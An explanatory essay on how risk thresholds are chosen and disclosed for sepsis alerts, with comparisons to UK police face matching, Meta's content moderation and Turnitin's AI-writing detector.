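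Fear of blame probably also lowers thresholds. After a missed case, a grieving family may have a lawyer examine the medical record, whereas 20 needless checks only tire some nurses. Alerts can also shift the blame to whoever dismisses them. An Ochsner clinician who declines to order a lactate test for a patient at very high risk must click a button labelled "Cancelling order, disregard protocol".

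Sendak and colleagues note that the law has long held individual clinicians accountable for their decisions. Shared CAIRE, a British research project, reports that frontline clinicians are wary of what AI will mean for their licences as well as their patients. Lowering a threshold may make a committee feel safer but leave the doctors who override the extra alerts feeling more exposed to blame.

No one advocates in a comparable way for protecting staff attention. Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and other trainees, and a finance department can price those hours. But when a nurse makes ten more phone calls during an existing shift, the hospital pays nothing extra and other patients wait longer.

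### How many false alarms people say they would accept

Researchers can measure preferences with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in, for example, the number of cancers found and false alarms raised. Researchers can then use the choices to estimate how many more false alarms people would accept to find one more cancer.

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) used this method for CT scans of the bowel. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that patients and professionals both thought it more important to reduce missed polyps and cancers than to reduce false alarms. It also reports that women would accept 500 false positives in breast screening to find one more cancer.

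That corresponds to a risk threshold of 0.2%. The clinicians asked about the ovarian tumour model ADNEX would accept at most 19 needless operations to treat one more cancer. But a false positive in screening usually leads to more tests, while in the ADNEX example it leads to extensive surgery, so the gap doesn't prove that patients are 26 times as tolerant of false positives as the most cautious clinician. In the one direct comparison here, patients and professionals favoured the same side of the trade-off.

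A woman deciding about screening also faces a small chance of being one of the 500, whereas nurses responding to a sepsis alert with the same ratio would have to check all 500 patients. At ten minutes each, that would take 83 hours for one extra case. Patients might choose a lower number if the survey included what else the nurses could do in that time.

The ratio of false to true alerts varies widely between hospitals. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54%, which equates to a range from 16 false alarms per true alert to fewer than one. Staff and managers may also want different things. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, hospital leaders called for early detection systems, while some professionals cited frequent false alarms as a reason for distrust.

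The doctors and nurses in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* wanted alerts that were trustworthy, unobtrusive and useful at the bedside. The researchers recommend finding out such preferences before anyone builds the model. These preferences don't necessarily show how staff would trade false alarms against missed cases, so it would help to ask for a number too, such as how many patients a nurse would willingly check to find one more case.

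### Who should decide?

A local committee knows its hospital. It can find out how many alerts the night shift can answer and change the threshold when staffing changes. But a small rural hospital may have no analysts and too few sepsis cases for a reliable test. Its committee can then do little more than approve the supplier's number. Hospitals could share the work, as Ochsner does across its sites. But patients with the same risk would still trigger an alert in one hospital group and not in another.

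A national standard could treat those patients alike, and a national body could consider harms that a single hospital tends to neglect, such as antibiotic resistance. But a national cut-off on the score would not work, because the same cut-off catches very different shares of cases at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues conclude that institutions should validate the model locally. A national body could set an acceptable range for the exchange rate and let each hospital choose a cut-off that keeps it within that range. The range would have to allow for differences in staffing, and a national measure can easily leave out false alarms, as SEP-1 does.

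Some clinicians would rather make the decision at the bedside, because they know the patient and are accountable for the outcome. In *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, intensive care staff preferred different alarm limits depending on why a patient was deteriorating. But a clinician can't correct for an alert that never fires, and may dismiss a true one. The emergency department review includes a study of 84 older patients in which a senior doctor had to confirm each alert. Confirmation raised specificity from 78% to 98% but cut sensitivity from 33% to 11%. The study is very small, but it suggests that clinicians who judge alerts at the bedside can miss many true cases. Doctors can keep control of treatment without each setting their own alert threshold, as they did at Duke.

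Nurses have a good claim to a vote on the threshold because they do most of the checking. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that hospitals give nurses tools they didn't help develop and don't govern. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he argues that redesigning an emergency department requires a nurse who works in triage as well as an expert in nursing software. By that standard, Michigan's single vote for nursing informatics isn't enough. Nurses might vote for fewer alerts to protect their own time, but they also see what happens to patients when sepsis goes untreated. A committee can also outvote them, though not under Michigan's unanimity rule.

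Patients and the public have the strongest claim to set the exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms, since both errors harm them. Someone with sepsis may be too confused to state a preference, so a panel would have to decide in advance. Jennifer James, a bioethicist at the University of California, San Francisco, would involve them even earlier. In Synapse's *The Anatomy of an Alert* (2026), she starts by asking whose experiences shape the problems chosen for medicine to solve.

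Judging by the screening figure of 500, a panel might ask for more checks than any ward could carry out. The hospital can reduce that risk by showing members the nursing hours and needless antibiotics alongside the missed cases. Members will still disagree, and the majority's choice won't suit every patient. That is a serious problem when an alert leads to surgery, but less so when it leads to a ten-minute check.

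In the invented hospital, the panel would have to say whether finding one more patient with sepsis is worth about 19 more false alarms. Members wouldn't need to understand AUROC or know what a score of 25 means to answer. If they said yes, the committee should try the loose threshold, provided the nurses agree that they can answer the extra alerts.

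## What must be disclosed, and to whom

If the invented hospital's committee adopts the loose threshold, other people will need to know the threshold, the reason for it, the errors it produces and who chose it to be able to judge that choice. None of the main American or European rules requires a hospital to publish all of this. The American rule that came closest applied to software suppliers, and its relevant part ends on 28 December 2026.

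### The American label for predictive tools

ONC certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, so ONC's conditions affect nearly all of them. ONC (2024) rewrote its conditions for decision-support tools in the HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, a certified system that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer tested and would maintain it, and how well it performed.

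A hospital could learn from this label that a model had been trained on patients very unlike the hospital's, but not how many false alarms to expect, because the developer filled in the label before the hospital picked the threshold. The developer could describe performance with an AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The label also named the tool's builder and funder, but not the committee that decided how many cases the alert would miss.

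ONC then proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would drop the label. According to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still drops the label. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that, to be certified, developers will no longer have to display the facts, keep them up to date or manage the tool's risks. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect two months later, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. In early December the label is therefore still a legal requirement, with about three weeks left.

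According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness at the proposal stage.

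The first reason is true but not decisive. A nurse treating a patient has no use for a list of 31 facts. But most of the public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That is plausible, since two-thirds of hospitals using predictive AI told ONC that a committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it. Evidence that those committees used the labels to make better choices would strengthen the argument. The requirement had applied for only about a year, so there had been little time for the labels to prove useful. The saving of $1.55 billion covers every criterion that ONC removed or revised, so we can't tell from it what the labels cost.

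Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital, which may need the information more, has less bargaining power.

### When a sepsis score is a medical device

ONC's argument that the FDA will look after safety depends on which software the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software must meet four criteria to be excluded. Software that analyses medical images or signals fails the first. The fourth is in effect a disclosure rule, because it requires that health professionals be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. A supplier can therefore avoid device regulation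 partly by explaining its product well.

A sepsis alert usually can't qualify this way. The FDA revised its guidance on the criteria on 6 January 2026, and JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that software meant for time-critical decisions remains a device. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's recommendations, which is worse when there is no time to check them. According to DocNotes' *clinical decision support* (2026), software that detects conditions such as sepsis, stroke or arrhythmias from real-time data counts as a device.

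The new guidance is less strict about slower predictions. In 2022 the FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion, which covers software that supports a professional's decisions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA has deleted this statement but hasn't accepted that risk scores can pass. Instead, the FDA lists several risk scores for which it will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of them predicts heart attacks and similar events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* adds that, under the same example, a score doesn't qualify if it uses inputs with no established relevance to the recommendation.

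Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much the guidance changes. DocNotes thinks it meaningfully expands what software can do without FDA oversight, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental shift. On either reading, a sepsis alert that monitors patients in real time is still a device, so the disagreement matters little here.

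Nonalgorithmic says that many decision-support tools inside hospital record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, and that once the label is gone, the rule against discrimination will be the only federal minimum standard for them. That rule might lead a hospital to check whether an alert misses more cases in one racial group, but it gives nobody a reason to publish how many cases the alert misses overall.

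The FDA reviewed Sepsis ImmunoScore and authorised it in April 2024. The software is meant for patients whose doctors already suspect an infection and have ordered a blood culture. It places each patient in one of four bands, from low to very high, according to their risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. The manufacturer, Prenosis, set the three thresholds that separate the bands.

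The company's published validation gives a likelihood ratio for each band, which is the number by which a doctor multiplies a patient's prior odds of sepsis to get the new odds. If the ratio were 8, a patient with a 20% risk beforehand would go from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% risk. For a patient who started at 5%, the same band would imply a risk of about 30%. A likelihood ratio is more useful to another hospital than a PPV because the hospital can apply it to its own base rate, though only if its patients resemble those in the study. But readers can't tell from a likelihood ratio why the line between medium and high lies where it does, or how many needless treatments somebody judged acceptable when drawing it there.

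### European duties that have not started

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which generally include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The supplier will have to state the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. A separate technical file must explain the main design choices and trade-offs, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a reason for a threshold. But that file is for regulators, so the hospital and its patients may never see it.

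The Act also requires human oversight. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority. These duties help much more with false alarms than with misses, because a nurse can dismiss an alert that looks wrong but can't override one that the system never sent. To find the misses, somebody has to review patients below the threshold, and a hospital could meet its duties for individual alerts without doing so.

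As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to August 2028. Until the duties apply, a European hospital that wants accuracy figures for a sepsis alert has to rely on other rules or on its contract.

### What research papers report and suppliers show

Researchers face a stricter standard than suppliers. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, they should describe any classification the model makes, give the rationale for it and explain how they identified the thresholds.

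| Rule or standard | Threshold | Reason for it | Error rates | Who chose it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 label (ends 28 December 2026) | No | No | Performance, not tied to a threshold | No | Users of the record system |
| EU AI Act (not yet applied to medical devices) | Not by name | Trade-offs, in a file for regulators | Accuracy and how the supplier measured it | No | Hospitals and regulators |
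| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, if the model classifies patients | Yes | Yes | No | Readers of research papers |

The checklist, though, applies to research papers and not to the alerts used on hospital wards. Wong and colleagues followed it when they tested Epic's model at four sites, and they explain that they aimed for 60% sensitivity to keep the sites comparable and to imitate a highly sensitive alert. A reader can therefore work out the trade-off at that threshold in some detail. But the researchers chose the threshold for the study, so a patient at one of the four health systems can't assume that the live alert uses it.

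Suppliers often show their own results only to customers and selected researchers. Wong and colleagues report that Epic's internal tests of the new model found AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025. By then the model had been on the market for about three years, and nobody outside the meeting could look up the patients, the definition of sepsis or the counting method used to produce the figures.

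The first version of Epic's model shows the limits of giving only customers access, though this is better than nothing. Epic said customers could see the full formula, but the model's reliance on antibiotic orders became widely known only after researchers published their results. The PPVs that Epic reported to the Saint Louis committee were also for thresholds the committee didn't use.

Hospitals' own documents have gaps too. Partners HealthCare published the exact rules behind its sepsis alerts and named the group that wrote them, which is more than most of the disclosure rules in the table would require. But it didn't estimate how many alerts would be false, so a nurse who finds that nine in ten are false can't tell whether the system is working as intended. Duke's fact sheet for Sepsis Watch gives a different prediction window from the one given by Duke's innovation institute, and readers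 need to know which is right to make much sense of any error rate.

Sometimes the most informative figures become public only because of a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests the software had held back, so if they were right, nearly three in five of its flags were false alarms. The suppliers are paid partly from the savings on denials, which gives them a reason to hold back too many requests.

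No label would have contained those numbers, since they describe what happened after launch. They also cover only one side of the trade-off, because they don't show how many of the requests the software approved would have failed a review.

### The case against disclosure

People who object to publishing thresholds often worry that somebody will exploit them. This concern is serious when the person being scored wants to avoid detection, as in fraud or the misuse of an AI company's chatbot, but weak for sepsis, because patients do not want to hide the disease. A tired nurse could delay entering a high pulse reading to keep a patient under the cut-off, but nurses who work with an alert every day will learn roughly where it fires even if the hospital does not publish the threshold.

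Suppliers are more likely to exploit a disclosure rule than patients are. If the rule requires a PPV but doesn't specify how to count it, a supplier can count per patient, which in Boston gave a PPV more than three times as high as counting per score. It can also include scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, which made Epic's first model look better than it was at Michigan. A useful rule would have to specify the unit of counting, the time window and the definition of a case. That would make it longer and more expensive to follow, which counts in ONC's favour.

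Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding a formula than for withholding a threshold. A competitor who learns that a hospital alerts at a score of 30, and that 42 of 50 patients with sepsis reach it, does not learn how the model computes the score. The hospital gets the patient counts from its own patients. A supplier might not want them disclosed if they make the product look bad, but buyers have good reason to want them for the same reason.

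The strongest objection is that a threshold that is right for one hospital can be badly wrong for another. Michigan needed a much lower threshold than Emory to catch the same share of cases. If Emory copied Michigan's published threshold, it would catch more cases but raise many more false alarms than it had planned for, while Michigan would miss many more patients using Emory's.

That is a reason to publish the base rate, the type of ward and the dates along with the figures, so that readers can at least judge whether the figures might apply elsewhere. It is also a reason to make the hospital, and not only the supplier, responsible for the disclosure. The label under HTI-1 could not have solved this problem, because every hospital that bought the tool got the same label from the developer.

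Hospital lawyers may also worry that a document stating that the hospital expects to miss eight patients a month would look bad in court after one of them has died. But the alert misses those patients whether or not anyone writes it down, and the hospital could use the same document to show that it had weighed the risk and kept other ways of finding sepsis. It is uncertain whether a jury would see it that way. To encourage honest figures, a legislature could protect hospitals that publish them, much as some laws protect internal safety reviews.

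### A sample disclosure

Everything in this example is invented. The hospital's 1,000 patients, including the 50 with sepsis, are one month's admissions, and the committee has adopted the loose threshold.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the alert does | Asks the ward nurse to check an adult inpatient for sepsis within 30 minutes. It fires once per stay. |
| Threshold | A score of 30 or more out of 100. The score is not a probability. |
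| Exchange rate | We accept up to 20 false alarms to flag one more patient with sepsis. Lowering the threshold from 45 to 30 adds 19 per extra patient. Lowering it again to 22 would add 45. |
| Expected alerts | 7 per 12-hour shift across the hospital, and more than 12 on about one shift in 40. One alert in ten is true. |
| Expected misses | 8 of 50 patients with sepsis each month get no alert (plausible range 5 to 11). If nurses check 80% of flagged patients, about 8 more get an alert that nobody acts on. |
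| Known weakness | In testing, the alert caught 7 of 12 cases in patients under 35, and 119 of 138 in older patients. |
| Source of the figures | A three-month silent trial on 3,000 of our own patients, each counted once. Sepsis means infection with new organ dysfunction, and only scores from before its onset count. |
| Approved by | The sepsis committee, by nine votes to two, on 2 March. Both ward nurses voted in favour. A panel of 12 patients had accepted the exchange rate. The two opponents wanted to keep 45 because night shifts are short of nurses. |
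| Next review | 2 September, or sooner if alerts average more than 9 per shift for two weeks, nurses check fewer than 70% of flagged patients, or the supplier changes the model. |

Dividing 422 flagged patients by the 60 shifts in a 30-day month gives about seven alerts per shift. At ten minutes a check, these take about 70 minutes of nursing time. Some shifts will be much busier than average, so the entry also includes the chance of such a shift. That estimate assumes that alerts arrive independently of one another. In a winter outbreak they wouldn't, and the true chance would be higher.

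The entry on misses has two parts because a test on past records gives only the first. The software flags 42 of the 50 patients with sepsis, but if nurses check four in five flagged patients, they reach about 34. A hospital that published only the 84% sensitivity would describe the software accurately but make patients' care look better than it is.

Most existing documents leave out the exchange rate, which is the entry that people outside the hospital can most easily argue with. Someone who thinks that 20 is too many can see that a threshold of 45 was available and how many more cases it would have missed, while someone who thinks 20 is too few can see how many more false alerts a threshold of 22 would have produced. The recorded dissent also helps, because the next committee will know to look at night shifts first.

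Other hospitals and regulators need the whole table, especially the source of the figures. Ward nurses should have only the number of alerts, the share that are true and the review date, so they know what to expect and when they can ask for a change. A leaflet for patients could explain that a computer alert flags about 42 of every 50 people who develop sepsis, that staff also look for it in other ways, and that anyone who suddenly feels worse should call a nurse even if no alert has gone off.

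At the September review, the hospital should add a column with the actual results. Suppose it shows ten alerts per shift, with only one in 15 correct. Before changing the threshold, the committee would have to find out whether the patients, the model or the way staff record observations had changed.

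## Thresholds in police face matching, content moderation and AI-text detection

A patient who sets off a correct sepsis alert gets treatment sooner. British police, the social media company Meta and the plagiarism-software company Turnitin also run systems that flag people above a threshold, but a correct flag from these systems can lead to an arrest, a deleted post or a charge of cheating. Most of the benefit of these flags goes to someone other than the person flagged.

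### How British police search for a face

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how alike two faces are and lists the photographs that score above a threshold. A trained operator looks through the list, and an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms.

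If the suspect isn't in the database, every face the search returns belongs to someone else. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of both kinds of error, using 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was among about 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. The last four columns of the table give the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one wrong person.

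| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned (all) | Black women | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so race alone doesn't explain the high rate for Black women. Wrong matches were also more common for people under 42 than for older people.

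The same threshold therefore involves very different trade-offs for different groups. If half of all searches are for people in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 produces about 1.6 searches with a wrong match for each extra person correctly found. That ratio rises to about six for pictures of Black women and falls to roughly one for every 45 extra people found for pictures of white people, although the last figure is based on very few wrong matches.

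As the laboratory points out, a wrong match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group. The laboratory also calculated who would be wrongly matched if the search pictures reflected the make-up of the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list, though they account for 1% of arrests. White men, who account for 69% of arrests, would still be the largest group at 29%.

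### A higher threshold that lasted a month

The Home Office saw draft results in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament. Police chiefs heard about the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The public learned of this only in December 2025, from documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

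Those documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match falls from 14,000 to 3,500. The police council's papers describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

Whether the reversal was reasonable depends on how many of the 10,500 lost leads pointed to the right person, and no figure for that has been published. The laboratory's results allow a rough guess. If the search pictures were as clear as the test photographs, and the higher threshold worked as 0.90 did in the test, it found 92% of the people in the database and returned nobody else. In that case, all 14 leads per 100 searches were correct, and only about 15 of the 100 searches were for someone in the database. Of the 56 leads at the old threshold, about 41 would have been false. Going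 back to that threshold would therefore have given the police about one more correct lead and 41 more false ones per 100 searches.

The real trade-off was probably less one-sided. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas a still from a security camera may be blurred or taken from above, so the right person may get a lower score. The higher threshold could therefore have lost many genuine matches, which would give the forces' complaint some substance. But the real database is about 100 times the size of the one in the test, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike. The police could have settled the question by following up a sample of the lost leads before they reversed the order. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether face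 matching is useful only to those who accept its biases.

The Home Office and the police council have refused to say what threshold they use now. The Home Office does say that the software, at the police's setting, found the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the database. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, at which at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, reports figures from an official inspection showing that police made 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

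### Who chose it, and who checks the matches

Jones told Parliament that a chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the police council, and has to balance fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office issues no guidance on it. This is much more centralised than sepsis alerts, where each hospital picks its own threshold, but the affected public has no more say.

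Regulators had little say either. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (2025), Preston, Lowe and colleagues, four officials who oversee local policing, complained that nobody had told the affected communities.

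The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match and must find other evidence before they act. If those checks work, a false match takes up some of an officer's time and the person in the database never hears about it, which would make a low threshold easier to justify. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest to the police council, but Preston and colleagues called the lack of known harm "more by luck than design".

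Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton. The software had matched him with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Officers held him for nearly ten hours, according to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. He is now suing Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and breaches of equality and data protection law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

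One arrest doesn't show how often the checks fail, but CaraComp reports that the inspectors found officers relying too heavily on possible matches in some cases, and forces failing to log their use of the software. Because the records were incomplete, the absence of reported wrongful arrests was not strong evidence that there were none.

Police cameras that scan passers-by for wanted people have a much better record on false alarms. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 99.5%. The threshold was 0.6, which can't be compared with the 0.80 used on the database because each algorithm has its own scale. The figures don't include wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. According to Jones, the Home Office has not decided what share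 of misidentifications would be acceptable, even for these cameras.

The government plans to replace the database's algorithm with one from the company Idemia. Police forces can start using it in 2027. The laboratory found settings at which the new algorithm is accurate and shows no significant differences between groups. Better software eases the trade-off, which changing the old algorithm's threshold could not do. But the Home Office also says that the police may later change the settings as a matter of operational policy, which is how the bias came back in 2024.

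In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promise a new watchdog and independent testing for bias. The law also needs to cover the threshold in use and any later change to it, because a test of the algorithm alone would not be enough. The old algorithm returned no wrong faces at 0.90, so it would have passed a test of false matches at that setting. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, which the government has not yet answered.

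### Meta moves its threshold both ways

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to score how likely a post or comment is to break its rules. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would require much higher confidence before the software took a post down. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user to complain. Kaplan estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which implies a PPV of 80% to 90%. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

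Meta stated its trade-off more plainly than most hospitals have, but neither Kaplan nor Zuckerberg said how much more harmful content the company would tolerate to avoid removing one harmless post.

Meta had earlier moved a threshold in the opposite direction. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had lowered the threshold for automatically hiding hostile comments from the usual 80% certainty to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the scores were calibrated, the 80% threshold meant accepting, at the margin, one wrongly hidden comment for every four hostile ones. The 25% threshold meant accepting three wrongly hidden comments for each hostile one, a ratio twelve times as high.

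One argument for the change is that threats and incitement may do more damage during a war, and the threshold should fall when a miss becomes more harmful. But mistaken removals also become more harmful, because people are using the platform to find relatives and document attacks. In December 2023 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, examined a video of the aftermath of a strike near al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta's software had removed the video while lower thresholds were in force. The Board found that it should have stayed up with a warning screen, and criticised Meta for removing valuable material this way. A Palestinian whose comment was removed could not have known that the same comment would have stayed up elsewhere.

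Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 gives some results of the later, stricter policy. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter. On Facebook, violent and graphic content's share of views rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, or two to three more views in every 10,000. Meta attributed this partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. The share for bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

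Both measures have gaps, so this trade-off may be worse than it looks. Software that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes even if it is no better at telling good posts from bad, so the fall in mistakes doesn't show that accuracy improved. Meta also counts a harmful post as missed only if it breaks Meta's rules, some of which it relaxed in the same month. As with sepsis, narrowing the definition of a case can remove misses from the figures. An average over all views also doesn't show who sees the content. Two extra views in 10,000 matter little to most users, but most of the extra bullying may reach a small number of people.

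### Turnitin chooses to miss some cheating

Turnitin sells software that compares students' essays with other texts, and in April 2023 it added a detector for AI-written prose. The detector scores passages of an essay and reports what percentage of the text AI probably wrote. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, said that year that the company let about 15% of AI writing go undetected to keep false positives below 1%. Turnitin later stopped showing a percentage for essays that scored below 20%, because false positives are more common at those scores.

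How well a low false-positive rate protects a student depends on how many students cheat. In an invented example, a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. If the detector flags 85 of those and 1% of the honest essays, about nine of the 94 flags are false, and the PPV is 90%. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the same rates produce 17 true flags and about ten false ones, and the PPV falls to 63%. Turnitin's promise of a false-positive rate below 1% could hold in both cases, but in the second, a teacher who treats a flag as near-certain proof would be wrong more than a third of the time.

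Independent testing supports part of what Turnitin says. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023) tried 14 detectors on 54 documents. Turnitin's was the most accurate, though none reached 80%. The detectors mistook AI writing for human writing more often than the reverse, particularly when the AI writing had been edited or paraphrased. Turnitin says it prefers this kind of error. But people had written only 18 of the documents, and some of those 18 had been machine-translated. Even a perfect result on 18 human texts would be compatible with a false positive rate of 15%, so the test can't confirm a rate of 1%. Both detectors and language models have also changed since the test.

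Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in the previous year, and at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the detector reached its results, and cited evidence that AI detectors are more likely to flag non-native English speakers. Switching the detector off had the same effect as setting a threshold that no paper could reach. Honest students at Vanderbilt no longer risk a false flag from the software, but they may lose out to classmates who cheat.

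### Alerts that help and alerts that accuse

| | Police face matching | Meta | Turnitin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | A chief constable, for all forces | The company | The company; universities can switch it off |
| Who suffers from a false alarm | An innocent person in the database | The author, and people who wanted to read the post | An honest student |
| Who suffers from a miss | Victims of crime | People whom the post targets or upsets | Other students, and employers who trust the degree |
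| How the choice became public | Journalists obtained documents | An announcement in 2025, a newspaper report in 2023 | The company said so |

The formula for setting a threshold compares the harm of a false alarm with the benefit of a true alert. For sepsis, both fall mainly on patients, and any hospital patient could be the missed case or the false alarm. A patient panel can therefore weigh the two errors roughly as one person would weigh two risks to themselves.

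A correct face match benefits a burglar's victims, while a wrong one harms somebody like Choudhury. Net benefit can still be calculated by choosing an exchange rate between the two, but the calculation then weighs one person's arrest against another person's stolen property. Criminal law has long given these unequal weight. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally as an exchange rate, this implies convicting only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

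The threshold for a face match can be much lower when the match is used as a police lead than when it is used to convict, provided officers treat it only as a lead. Checking where someone was on the night of a burglary does them little harm, but if officers arrest on the match alone, the same threshold is far too low. Police could therefore reduce the harm of false matches at any threshold, without losing true ones, by requiring stricter checks before an arrest.

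The argument for using a single exchange rate even for accusations depends on everybody running similar risks. Innocent people also benefit when the police catch burglars, and someone who didn't know whether they would be burgled or misidentified might accept some risk of misidentification to reduce the risk of burglary. But at a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a wrong person almost 100 times as often as a search for a white woman who wasn't in it, and Black women don't get 100 times as much protection from burglary in return. People who have never been in custody get the protection but run no risk of a false match from these searches, because their photographs aren't in the database.

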